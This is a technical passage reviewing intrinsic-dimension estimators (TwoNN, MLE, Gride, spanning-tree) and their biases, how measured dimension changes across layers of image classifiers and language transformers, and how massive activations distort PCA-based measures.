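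In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) use this estimator to assess image networks without labels. They cite a theorem by Costa and Hero that establishes the growth law for independent random points on a compact manifold with bounded density. Uneven density changes the law's constant factor, which shifts the height of the line but not its slope. This holds only in the limit of large samples, but bounded density is a weaker requirement than the locally constant density that TwoNN assumes.

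The same estimator is also called the "persistent homology dimension". Persistent homology is a method from topology that links points at increasing distances and records how the shape changes. At distance zero, every point is a separate piece. A piece's lifetime is the distance at which it merges with another, and these distances are the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree. The lifetimes therefore add up to the tree's length, so the zero-dimensional persistent homology dimension equals the spanning-tree dimension. Persistent homology can also track loops and cavities, which lead to further definitions of dimension.

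A small error in the slope can cause a large error in the dimension. Binnie and colleagues show that an error of ε changes the estimated dimension from d to d/(1 − εd). An error of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 11 when the true dimension is 10, but 100 when it is 50. An error slightly above 0.02 would make the estimate for a true dimension of 50 negative.

### Samples that are too even, or not even enough

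Mordacq and colleagues tested three estimators on up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three dimensions. Each interior point's two nearest neighbours are the same distance away, so the ratio of those distances is 1 and adds ln 1 = 0 to TwoNN's sum. Only the two end points add to the sum, by about ln 2 each. For n points, TwoNN therefore estimates a dimension of about n/(2 ln 2), which is about 144 for 200 points and grows in proportion to n.

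The MLE fails less badly. With k = 10, a typical point's neighbours lie at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 spacings, which gives an estimate of about 1.4 no matter how many points the helix has. The spanning tree runs along the helix, so adding points leaves its length almost unchanged. The slope is therefore close to 0, and the estimate converges to the correct value, 1.

The even spacing causes the problem, because both TwoNN and the MLE assume that the points are scattered independently at random. Randomly keeping one point in a hundred from a very long, evenly spaced sample would make the gaps irregular and bring TwoNN's estimate close to 1. Real activations are never this regular, but Mordacq and colleagues argue that a milder version of the problem affects self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data, because their training makes the positions of different points depend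 on one another. The helix shows that such dependence can make TwoNN's estimate badly wrong, but not how large the error is in a real network.

The tree estimator and TwoNN both fail on the sample of 101 equidistant points from the winding curve. A tree on n of these points has n − 1 links of the same length, so the slope is about 1 and the tree estimator's formula for d breaks down. TwoNN fails because every ratio is 1.

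Near-duplicates, by contrast, make TwoNN underestimate the dimension. Suppose a data set has a true dimension of 20, so ln m averages 0.05, but a tenth of the inputs have a near-copy a hundred times closer than the next neighbour. For each of those inputs, ln m is ln 100, or 4.6. The average rises to about 0.51, and the estimate drops from 20 to 2. Either leaving out the largest ratios, as Facco and colleagues advise, or removing duplicates before the analysis guards against this.

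### Noise and curvature

Noise that is negligible in any one unit can dominate the distances between neighbours. In a layer of 4,096 units, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per unit moves a point by about 0.64, because the squared displacements add up. Two noisy copies of the same activation vector would be about 0.9 apart. If true neighbours are closer than that, the distances mostly reflect the noise, which has as many dimensions as the layer has units.

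All the estimators that Binnie and colleagues tested were vulnerable to Gaussian noise. The spanning-tree estimator tended to overestimate, although Mordacq and colleagues present robustness to noise as one of its advantages. A few outliers had little effect on most estimators. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) found that TwoNN was among the best performers on clean data but more sensitive to noise than most of the others. The survey also warns that a larger sample may not help. With more points, neighbours are closer together, and the distances TwoNN uses can shrink from the scale of the manifold to the scale of the noise.

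Larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise but take in more of the manifold's curvature, a conflict that *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation* calls the noise-curvature dilemma. Binnie and colleagues compared how curvature affects the MLE and local PCA, which runs PCA separately on each point's neighbours and counts the large eigenvalues. They spread 10,000 points over a torus, a two-dimensional surface, and counted how often each method wrongly gave a dimension of 3. As the neighbourhoods grew, this error became more common for local PCA, starting on the inner side of the torus, and less common for the MLE. They suggest that curvature affects local PCA more because it fits a flat surface, while the MLE uses only distances from a central point.

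### Underestimation in high dimensions

Even when points are noise-free, independent and evenly spread, estimates are too low if the true dimension is high. Doimo drew 32,000 points from cubes of several dimensions. Using the first and second neighbours, Gride gave 1.97 for the two-dimensional square and 34 for the 50-dimensional cube. Using the 16th and 32nd neighbours lowered the latter estimate to 30. Estimates from spanning trees can also be too low. On 1,000 points from spheres, Binnie and colleagues obtained almost exactly 4 for a four-dimensional sphere but between 7.5 and 7.7 for an eight-dimensional one.

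A calculation for a cube with sides of length 1 helps to explain the shortfall:

| True dimension | Radius of a ball with 1/32,000 of the cube's volume | Growth in radius when a ball takes in twice as many points | Growth in tree length when the sample is four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 41% | 2.00 times |
| 10 | 0.32 | 7.2% | 3.48 times |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.4% | 3.89 times |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.7% | 3.94 times |

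With 32,000 points, a ball of the size in the second column should contain about one neighbour. In two dimensions the ball is tiny, but in 50 its radius is longer than the side of the cube. Much of the ball then lies outside the cube, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the formulas assume. The estimators therefore give too low a dimension. More data does not solve the problem, because shrinking the radius to 0.1 in 50 dimensions would take more than 10^62 points. In the last two columns, the values for 50 and 100 dimensions are also so close that small errors can hide the difference.

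Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the MLE on manifolds of known dimension and found that the bias grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Earlier demonstrations mostly used low dimensions, where the bias is small. They consider the shortage of high-dimensional tests a serious gap because current networks produce very long vectors, with 4,096 coordinates in the latest version of DINO, an image model. Vectors this long could have an intrinsic dimension too high for these estimators to measure accurately, though their length doesn't prove that they do.

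A common response is to treat each estimate as a lower bound, as Ansuini and colleagues did, and to trust comparisons between layers. Schulte and Rügamer object that such comparisons require a consistent bias, and argue that the bias cannot be consistent because estimates often rise from one layer to the next, while the true dimension cannot. The estimates are also unreliable as lower bounds, because noise raises them and the shape of the manifold can push them above the true dimension. For example, the rotations of four-dimensional space, known as SO(4), form a six-dimensional curved set. Binnie and colleagues found that, with 2,500 points and large neighbourhoods, the MLE overestimated the dimension of SO(4) but underestimated that of a six-dimensional sphere.

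They concluded that no method performed satisfactorily on curved or unevenly sampled data with more than six dimensions. Most published estimates for hidden layers are above six, including the 15 to 22 reported for language models. An estimate of 18 is good evidence that a layer's activations have far fewer local degrees of freedom than an unstructured cloud of points in thousands of dimensions, but it does little to show whether the number is 18 or 25.

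### Checking an estimate

Repeating the calculation on half the data and then a quarter shows whether the estimate has settled. If it rises with sample size, the sample may still be too small, but a larger sample also brings neighbours closer together, where noise can raise the estimate. To separate the effects of sample size and scale, a researcher can compare TwoNN on a quarter of the points with Gride on all the points, using the fourth and eighth neighbours for Gride. Both work at about the same scale, so if they agree, scale explains the change. Doimo made a similar comparison on the handwritten 1s, and four estimators roughly agreed at similar scales even though the number of images they used ranged from about 1,700 to 6,700.

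Researchers should report the results at each scale separately, since an average can hide a trend. For three language models, Schulte and Rügamer plotted Gride's estimates for six pairs of neighbours, from the first and second to the 32nd and 64th, alongside the average of those estimates.

Different estimators can disagree even about which of two clouds has the higher dimension. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of each text as a cloud of points in a language model and applied four estimators. Every pair of estimators correlated above 0.45 across texts. They describe this as substantial, but at 0.45 one estimate accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the other. TwoNN differed most from the rest, and persistent homology dimension agreed best with the others, with correlations above 0.67. The study excluded texts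 of fewer than 150 tokens because their estimates were unstable. Agreement between estimators is reassuring only if they rest on different assumptions, so a researcher using TwoNN learns more by adding a spanning-tree estimator than by adding the MLE.

Local PCA offers another independent comparison, but its estimate depends heavily on the rule for counting eigenvalues. Binnie and colleagues applied eight rules, at their default settings, to 5,000 points from a curved six-dimensional manifold and got estimates from 5.3 to 11.1. They recommend an estimator called ESS, which compares the volumes of small simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and did well on every criterion except difficult nonlinear data. But ESS is slow. Doimo timed it at about 80 minutes on 50,000 small images, compared with two minutes each for TwoNN, the MLE and Gride.

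Synthetic data provide the most direct check, because their true dimension is known. A researcher can generate clouds with the same number of points and units as the real layer, add a plausible amount of noise, and see which true dimensions produce the estimate obtained from the layer. On Doimo's cubes, for instance, an estimate of 34 corresponded to a true dimension of 50. The conversion depends on the shape, as SO(4) and the sphere show, so the test needs several shapes and gives a range of possible dimensions. It also needs the same settings for the synthetic and real data. Binnie and colleagues found that the settings that worked best on one data set often did poorly on another, and that with enough tuning they could get local PCA to return the right answer for almost any manifold whose dimension they already knew.

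## How measured dimension changes from layer to layer

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension at every layer of a network and plot the results against depth. In image classifiers, the curve typically rises over the early layers and then falls towards the output. Many papers conclude that networks first expand their data into more dimensions and then compress them. Schulte and Rügamer argue that in almost all networks the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the rising estimates must reflect something else.

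### The hump in image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues published the first systematic set of these profiles in 2019. They used 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: AlexNet, eight networks from the VGG family and five from the ResNet family. They passed 500 images from each of seven categories through every network, ran TwoNN on each category separately and averaged the seven estimates at each layer. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated dimension rose to a peak of between 100 and 120, about 20 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, then fell to around ten at the output. The rise was smaller in AlexNet.

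TwoNN's bias in high dimensions makes the height of the peaks much less certain than the shape of the curve. Ansuini and colleagues point out that the output layer needs about ten dimensions, since ten yes-or-no coordinates can distinguish 1,024 categories and ImageNet has about 1,000. This argument holds only for yes-or-no coordinates, because a thousand categories could sit at separate points around a circle, which has one dimension, and a linear classifier could still pick out each of them.

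To check whether the number of images mattered, they adapted VGG-16 to 1,440 images of 40 objects and repeated the estimates on random subsets, the smallest with 90 images. The estimates were stable, but this is weaker support than it seems. In 20 dimensions, using 16 times as many points shortens the distance to the nearest neighbour by only 13 per cent, so all the estimates were made at nearly the same scale.

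*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared TwoNN, the MLE and a calibrated version of Gride on the same activations from four pretrained classifiers. All three estimates rose and then fell across the layers. However, all three methods use ratios of neighbour distances, so they could share an error. The paper notes that the early peak is consistent with ratios close to 1 inflating the estimates.

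### Brightness and training

Ansuini and colleagues used the digits of random brightness to test what causes the rise. They first trained a small network on ordinary handwritten digits and found no initial rise. When they trained the same design on the altered digits, whose estimated input dimension was about 3 instead of 13, the profile had a hump. They attribute the hump to the early layers learning to remove brightness, which is irrelevant to which digit an image shows. Removing it would leave the cloud no longer stretched along one line, so the estimate would rise. Photographs also vary in brightness and contrast, so the same process may contribute to the rise on ImageNet, but the experiment shows only that it can produce a rise.

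The hump also depends on training. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the estimated dimension barely changed from layer to layer. As a VGG-16 network was trained on small photographs, the estimates increased in the early and middle layers and decreased in the last ones. In a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, the estimate did not fall across the last layers. Layer width does not explain the hump, because the estimate in VGG-16 kept rising after the layers had begun to narrow.

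### Could PCA have found the same thing?

The gap in VGG-16's last hidden layer, between about 200 principal components and an intrinsic dimension of about 18, could mean that the activations have nonlinear structure or that TwoNN underestimates the dimension. To separate these explanations, Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian surrogate, artificial data with the same covariance as the real activations but no other structure. If TwoNN's bias explained the whole gap, its estimate for the surrogate would be similarly low. Instead, the surrogate's estimate was much higher and kept growing with sample size, while the estimate for the real activations stayed low and stable.

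They describe the surrogate's estimate as two orders of magnitude larger, which would put it near 1,800. That is hard to believe because, by a rough calculation, TwoNN would return only about 400 for 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, and less if the variances differed. The true gap was probably smaller, but it still shows that covariance alone does not explain the low estimate.

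They conclude that the activations lie on curved manifolds. Curvature could explain a high linear dimension and a low intrinsic dimension, but so could a collection of separate flat pieces pointing in different directions. They also cite the smooth decline of the eigenvalues, with no clear gap between large and small ones, as a sign of curvature. This is weak evidence, because the eigenvalues of a Gaussian cloud can also decline smoothly.

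PCA also failed to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Across the layers of VGG-16, the 90 per cent count followed much the same profile with trained weights as with random ones, while the TwoNN profiles for the two sets of weights were very different. The small sample may have hidden some of the difference in the PCA counts, because with only 500 images the 90 per cent count for one category cannot exceed 450, however many directions the layer uses.

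### Profiles in transformers

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps one vector for each input token and updates it at every layer. An attention step passes information between tokens, and a small network called the MLP then processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's existing vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. To treat the whole input as a single point at a given layer, some researchers average the token vectors and others keep only the last token's vector.

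In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged the vectors and used TwoNN to estimate dimension in ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. In versions with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the estimated dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 respectively in the first third of the layers. It then stayed between 5 and 7 for more than half the network before rising back towards its value at the input. They attribute this final rise to the training task, which requires the model to recover missing parts of its input.

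Measured dimension followed a different pattern in iGPT, which generates images pixel by pixel. In the small version, it had a single peak of about 25. In the medium and large versions, it peaked at 28 and 32, fell to 22, and then rose to a second, lower peak. Doimo found the same patterns with Gride, using the second and fourth neighbours. A preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 gave three peaks.

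Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models of about 7 billion parameters. They estimated dimension from the last token's vector in samples of 10,000 excerpts, each 20 tokens long, from books, web text and Wikipedia. The estimated dimension was of the order of ten, in layers of 4,096 units. It peaked from about layer 7 to layer 20 of 32 in four of the models, and from about layer 17 to layer 23 in the fifth, OPT. All five models had a second, usually lower, peak near the last layer.

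The study's controls show that the peak in language models depends on both training and meaningful input. When the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension estimates stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia, a model with public copies from different stages of training, the peak grew and sharpened as training went on.

Researchers disagree about whether meaningful information is associated with low or high dimension. Valeriani and colleagues associate it with low dimension because, in ESM-2, about 80 per cent of a protein's nearest neighbours in the low plateau belonged to the same evolutionary superfamily, against 40 per cent in the last hidden layer. Cheng and colleagues associate it with high dimension because small classifiers trained on the activations first reached their best accuracy on grammar and meaning during the peak.

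The two results may be compatible. The classifiers' accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak, so the later layers still contained the information. A classifier can learn to use a direction with little variance, whereas nearest neighbours reflect a property only if it has a large effect on distance. Information could therefore become readable by a classifier at the peak and start to determine the nearest neighbours later. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the different methods explain part of the disagreement.

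The profile also depends on where in a layer researchers measure it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tested 28 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. The dimension of the vectors that the MLPs add to the residual stream rose to a clear peak and then fell, while the dimension of the residual stream itself changed more smoothly, often in one direction. On science and mathematics questions, the accuracy of the model's intermediate answers always rose most sharply after the peak. In larger models doing arithmetic, accuracy began to rise after a low point in dimension. Joshi and colleagues call the link between dimension and decisions correlational.

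### Repeated words and the choice of scale

The choice of text can also change the profile. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built eleven sets of 10,000 passages, each ending in a noun. The number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000 across the sets. They applied Gride to the last token's vectors.

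Vectors for the same word tend to form a cluster, so Gride's estimate depends on whether the neighbours it uses fall inside that cluster. With 25 nouns, for example, each noun ends 400 passages. If Gride compares the eighth and 16th neighbours, both can come from the same noun, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context. If it compares the 256th and 512th, the farther neighbour must come from a different noun, and the estimate mixes variation within a word with differences between words. Osman and colleagues predicted that the change would begin when the number of passages per noun equals the rank of the farther neighbour. Their prediction used no fitted parameters and held in all eight models they tested.

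This effect reversed a comparison between nouns and prepositions in the model Qwen3-8B. Prepositions had the higher estimated dimension when both samples had 25 words with 400 passages each. In ordinary text, nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43.

The central peak appeared at all six scales, whether the estimate described variation within words or between them. A second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, but only in sets close to the changeover between the two. Osman and colleagues consider this peak an artefact, because the clusters in those sets loosened with depth and neighbours from other words began to enter the estimate. The same effect may contribute to the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues found, since they did not control how often each final word occurred.

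A profile can also change shape because the researcher changes scale partway through. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) chose Gride's scale by looking for a plateau, which for the speech model WavLM led to one scale in the first third of the layers and a smaller one in the rest. Choosing the best scale for each layer is reasonable for describing that layer, but a bend where the scale changes may not reflect a change in the network. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that, at small scales, estimated dimension correlated strongly with how closely models resembled one another, but at larger scales the correlations weakened and sometimes changed sign.

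### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The objection by Schulte and Rügamer concerns Lipschitz maps. A map is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. Their argument has four premises:

1. The layers of almost all neural networks are Lipschitz maps.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.
3. TwoNN, the MLE and Gride all estimate the pointwise dimension.
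4. Their estimates rise over the early layers.

They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even as a comparison between layers.

Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling, normalization and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs stay within fixed bounds, and the argument still works in that case. The argument does not cover discontinuous steps, such as passing a token only to the few highest-scoring parts of a layer.

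The second premise has a short proof. Data within a small distance ρ of a point lie within Lρ of the point's new position after the layer, so the share of the data within Lρ afterwards is at least the share within ρ before. If the pointwise dimension is d before the layer and e after, the earlier share shrinks like ρ^d and the later one like (Lρ)^e. Apart from constant factors, (Lρ)^e must therefore be at least ρ^d for every small ρ. If e were larger than d, (Lρ)^e would shrink faster than ρ^d and eventually become smaller, whatever the value of L, so e cannot exceed d.

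Mixing several categories does not explain why the estimates conflict with the theorem. If the data lie on several separate manifolds, the theorem applies to each of them. Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN separately on seven ImageNet categories in ResNet-34, and the estimates still rose.

For language models, they make the stronger claim that the true dimension is zero in every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts of finite length can be put in one infinite list, and a set of points that can be listed has dimension zero. Probability leads to the same result. Each prompt that can occur has a fixed, nonzero chance of occurring, so the share of the data in a ball around its vector never falls below that chance, however small the ball becomes.

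Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this claim to images, because light varies continuously and pixels record only rounded values of it. But the number of possible digital images of a given size is also finite, so the distinction depends on treating images as samples of something continuous. The proof for text is correct, but the strict definition it uses depends on a limit at distance zero, which is not what researchers want to know about. An estimate of 15 for a language model is unaffected by that limit, because it describes how the model's vectors spread out at the distances between neighbours.

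### One token is only part of a layer

The theorem compares everything that enters a layer with everything that leaves it. It applies to the profiles of VGG networks because researchers record the whole layer. In transformers, they usually record only one token's vector per input. The next layer updates that vector using the vectors of many tokens, so its true dimension can rise.

Suppose every input has two tokens. The first token's vector varies along a line segment, and the second token's vector is always the same. The cloud of last-token vectors is then a single point, with dimension 0. If attention adds the first vector to the second, the cloud becomes a line segment, with dimension 1. The two tokens' vectors taken together have dimension 1 both before and after the layer.

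Averaging has the same problem. If the two tokens hold the numbers a and −a, their average is always 0. After ReLU, their average is |a|/2, which varies with a.

Many vision transformers, for example, add a special token to collect information for classification, and its starting vector is the same for every image. The dimension of that token's cloud must rise from zero if the model is to tell images apart. Schulte and Rügamer used this token for their vision-transformer profiles, so the rise in those profiles does not contradict the theorem. For text, the contradiction depends on the separate claim that the dimension is zero everywhere.

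### How an estimate can rise while the dimension stays the same

Even where the theorem applies, it describes the limit as distances approach zero, while TwoNN uses the distances between the sampled points. An example of the difference is the flat sheet 100 units long and 1 wide, with 20 points scattered over it at random, passing through a layer that divides its length by 100 and leaves its width unchanged.

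| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sheet | 100 × 1 | 1 × 1 |
| True dimension | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance to the nearest neighbour | about 2.5 | about 0.11 |
| Average distance to the second-nearest | about 5 | about 0.17 |
| Typical TwoNN estimate | a little above 1 | about 2 |

Before the layer, neighbours are usually farther apart than the sheet is wide, so the points are spread out almost as if they lay on a line. Afterwards they are spread over a square. (The distances ignore the edges of the sheet, and any single sample of 20 points would give a rough estimate.)

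The layer never moves two points farther apart, so it is Lipschitz with L = 1, and neighbours get closer, as the proof requires. But the theorem doesn't prevent the TwoNN estimate from rising. TwoNN depends on the ratio of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours, and a smaller ratio gives a higher estimate. Here the ratio drops from about 2 to about 1.5.

With 10,000 points instead of 20, the nearest neighbour on the original sheet would be about 0.05 away. TwoNN would then give about 2 both before and after the layer, so the rise would disappear. Collecting enough points to do this is rarely possible for real activations, because in 20 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes about a million times as many points.

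So the third premise holds only in the limit of unlimited data. The reply explains how the estimates can rise, but it also supports Schulte and Rügamer's point that the bias changes from layer to layer, because layers change the shape of the cloud. A rising estimate is therefore not evidence of new degrees of freedom. The same happened with real images, the digits of random brightness, whose estimate rose once the early layers undid the stretching.

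Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator's values should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This standard seems too strict for small samples. Twenty points scattered over the long sheet look almost exactly like 20 points scattered along a slightly noisy line, so an estimator has little basis for giving a dimension of 2.

### What drives the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the rise. They passed 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and recorded the last token's vector at each layer. Every layer has 4,096 units, so the number of units could not be the cause. The average cosine similarity between vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree, was not a good explanation either. It was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, and it changed little with depth.

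Distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer, and in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two neighbours are 1 and 1.2 away, the ratio of their distances corresponds to a dimension of about 5. Adding 5 to both distances gives 6 and 6.2, whose ratio corresponds to a dimension of about 30. The vectors also became longer with depth, which Schulte and Rügamer consider the likely source of the growing distances. However, multiplying every vector by the same number would not raise the estimate, because all the ratios would stay the same. In the convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer tested, the vectors mostly became shorter.

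The spread of variance across directions is a better candidate. Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the normalized spectrum, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. In all three language models, it rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the Gride estimates did. They found similar agreement in three vision transformers and four convolutional networks. Unlike the pointwise dimension, entropy can rise under a Lipschitz map. For example, turning the 100 by 1 sheet into a square raises the effective rank from almost 1 to 2.

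The evidence for this link is a set of plots with two vertical scales, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Two curves that both rise and then fall will look alike on such a plot even if they have different causes. Entropy also cannot determine the estimate by itself, because the Gaussian surrogate has the same covariance as the real activations, and therefore the same entropy, but a much higher TwoNN estimate. At most, entropy may explain how the estimate changes from layer to layer.

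The results from untrained networks are harder to reconcile with the idea that entropy drives the estimates. In VGG-16, the PCA counts had similar profiles before and after training, but the TwoNN profiles differed. This does not directly contradict the idea, because a 90 per cent PCA count and an entropy can behave differently. Schulte and Rügamer tested only trained networks. If entropy does drive the estimates, its profile in an untrained VGG-16 should be nearly flat, like the TwoNN profile.

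### What remains of expansion and compression

The rise is a repeatable result of training. It means that variation in more directions becomes large enough to affect the distances between neighbours. The name "expansion" is misleading if readers take it to mean that the data gain degrees of freedom, which is impossible in a convolutional network.

The word "compression" also needs care, even though a layer can lower the true dimension. A layer that stretched the square back into a 100 by 1 sheet would lower the estimate from 2 to about 1 without removing any information. Training a classifier may well cause such stretching, because categories are easier to distinguish when they are farther apart. The low values near the output therefore don't alone show that a network has discarded information.

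In language models, information missing from the last token's vector at one layer may still be elsewhere in the network, because that vector can regain information from the other tokens. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect which words an input contained. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers but tended to rise again after the peak in dimension.

Anyone comparing layers should keep the inputs, the type of vector and the neighbour ranks fixed, and measure the whole profile at several scales. A Gaussian surrogate at every layer would test more directly whether changes in the covariance are enough to produce a hump. Ansuini and colleagues used one only for the last hidden layer of VGG-16. If the surrogates' estimated dimension also rose and fell with depth, changes in the covariance would be enough; otherwise, the explanation would have to involve structure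 that covariance misses.

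## What covariance leaves out when activations are not Gaussian

The Gaussian surrogate for VGG-16 showed that a layer's activations can have structure that their covariance does not capture. Another weakness is that a few enormous vectors can determine nearly all of the covariance in language models.

### What a Gaussian guarantees

A Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix C has the density

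p(x) = constant × exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The formula's only parameters are μ and C (the constant depends on C), so two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance are identical. In principal component coordinates, C is diagonal, so the exponent is a sum with one term per component, and the density is a product with one factor per component. The scores are therefore independent, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others.

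If activations are jointly Gaussian, their means and covariances determine the whole distribution, and uncorrelated principal component scores are independent. Neither is guaranteed after a ReLU. Let z be a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two units output ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A Gaussian with those values would be negative a quarter of the time, but each output is never negative and is exactly zero half the time. Because the two variances are equal, the principal components lie along the units' difference, which is z, and their sum, which is |z|. These scores are uncorrelated, yet z completely determines |z|. PCA therefore finds two directions, with 73 and 27 per cent of the variance, even though both units depend on the same single variable.

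Covariance can also miss clusters. Suppose a cloud has equal numbers of points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both coordinates have variance ½ and their covariance is 0, but they are dependent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would have 22 per cent of its points within half a unit of the centre, where this cloud has none.

A Gaussian description of sparse features leaves out the events of interest, which are the inputs that activate a feature. A feature that is 1 for one input in 100 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its active value is about ten standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would produce a value that high less than once in 10^22 draws, so the feature would almost never be clearly on in a Gaussian surrogate.

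Heavy tails often come from differences in vector length between inputs. Take two independent Gaussian units with variance 1, and multiply both by 10 for one input in ten. They remain uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 10.9. But if one unit has the value 20, the input is almost certainly one of the multiplied ones, so the other unit is probably large too. Each unit's overall standard deviation is 3.3, which describes neither the multiplied inputs, where it is 10, nor the rest, where it is 1.

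### Outlier units and massive activations

Language models contain extreme versions of this last case. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), as summarized in Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), showed that a few outlier units, or "rogue dimensions", dominate the cosine similarity between a model's vectors for words in context. For example, if 4,095 units vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and one more unit always outputs 100, two unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71.

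Centring removes a constant shared by all tokens, so such a constant does not affect PCA. In 2024, Sun and others described massive activations, which are huge values in a few units at a few token positions. They can be almost the same whatever the input, and *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. Centring does not remove them because only some tokens have them, so they still affect PCA.

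Suppose ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, and one token in 100 lies at a distance of 100 from the rest, always in the same direction. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99. The first component therefore holds 99 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 1.02, however many directions the ordinary tokens vary in. It is realistic to assume a shared direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B emerge at one layer, after which the affected vector points the same way for different inputs and keeps a stable length through the middle layers.

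Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models and found between 70 and 99.9 per cent. They also recalculated it without the first token of each passage:

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
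| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Leaving out the first token works for GPT-2, and for Llama if the text begins with the special marker that Llama normally receives. It does little for Pythia or Qwen, presumably because tokens at other positions also have massive activations. In Gemma, leaving out all the special tokens reduces the share to 15 per cent.

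The share also depends on how researchers divide the text into passages. In another test on Pythia-160M, it was 88 per cent with passages of 128 tokens, 67 per cent with 512 and 33 per cent with 2,049. Longer passages probably dilute the few extreme tokens, although the longest ones also joined several texts together. The highest participation ratio compatible with these shares rises from 1.3 to 9.2, even though the model is the same.

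Vision transformers can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, the first principal component holds 96 per cent of the variance across image patches. It holds only about 4 per cent in versions of the model with registers, extra tokens that the network can use as working space.

### A valley made by one token

Massive activations can also create a pattern in linear dimension across layers. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 94 per cent of the variance at layer 3, 93 per cent at layer 12 and 11 per cent at the last layer. Linear dimension measured over all tokens would therefore fall sharply and then rise again.

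Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, explain this valley with a short theorem about uncentred data. Let M be the squared length of one token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every vector onto the direction of the first and adding up the squares gives M + αR, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the others align with it. The top singular direction has the largest such sum of any direction, so

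σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

If one vector has length 100 and 99 others have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 99. A single direction then holds at least 99 per cent of the total, even if α is zero.

An experiment on LLaMA3 8B tested the explanation by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the start marker's vector. This kept the vector within twice the length of the others, and the normalized entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In two Pythia models, the long vector and the low entropy appeared together about 1,000 steps into a 143,000-step training run.

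Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that the middle layers compress what the model represents, keeping high-level context and discarding redundancy. Their experiment is good evidence that one token causes the fall in entropy, but it doesn't show that the other tokens' vectors occupy fewer directions. To show that, one would have to measure those tokens separately. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component holds only 3 per cent of those tokens' variance. Cheng and colleagues' intrinsic-dimension profiles avoid this particular problem because they use only the last token of each excerpt.

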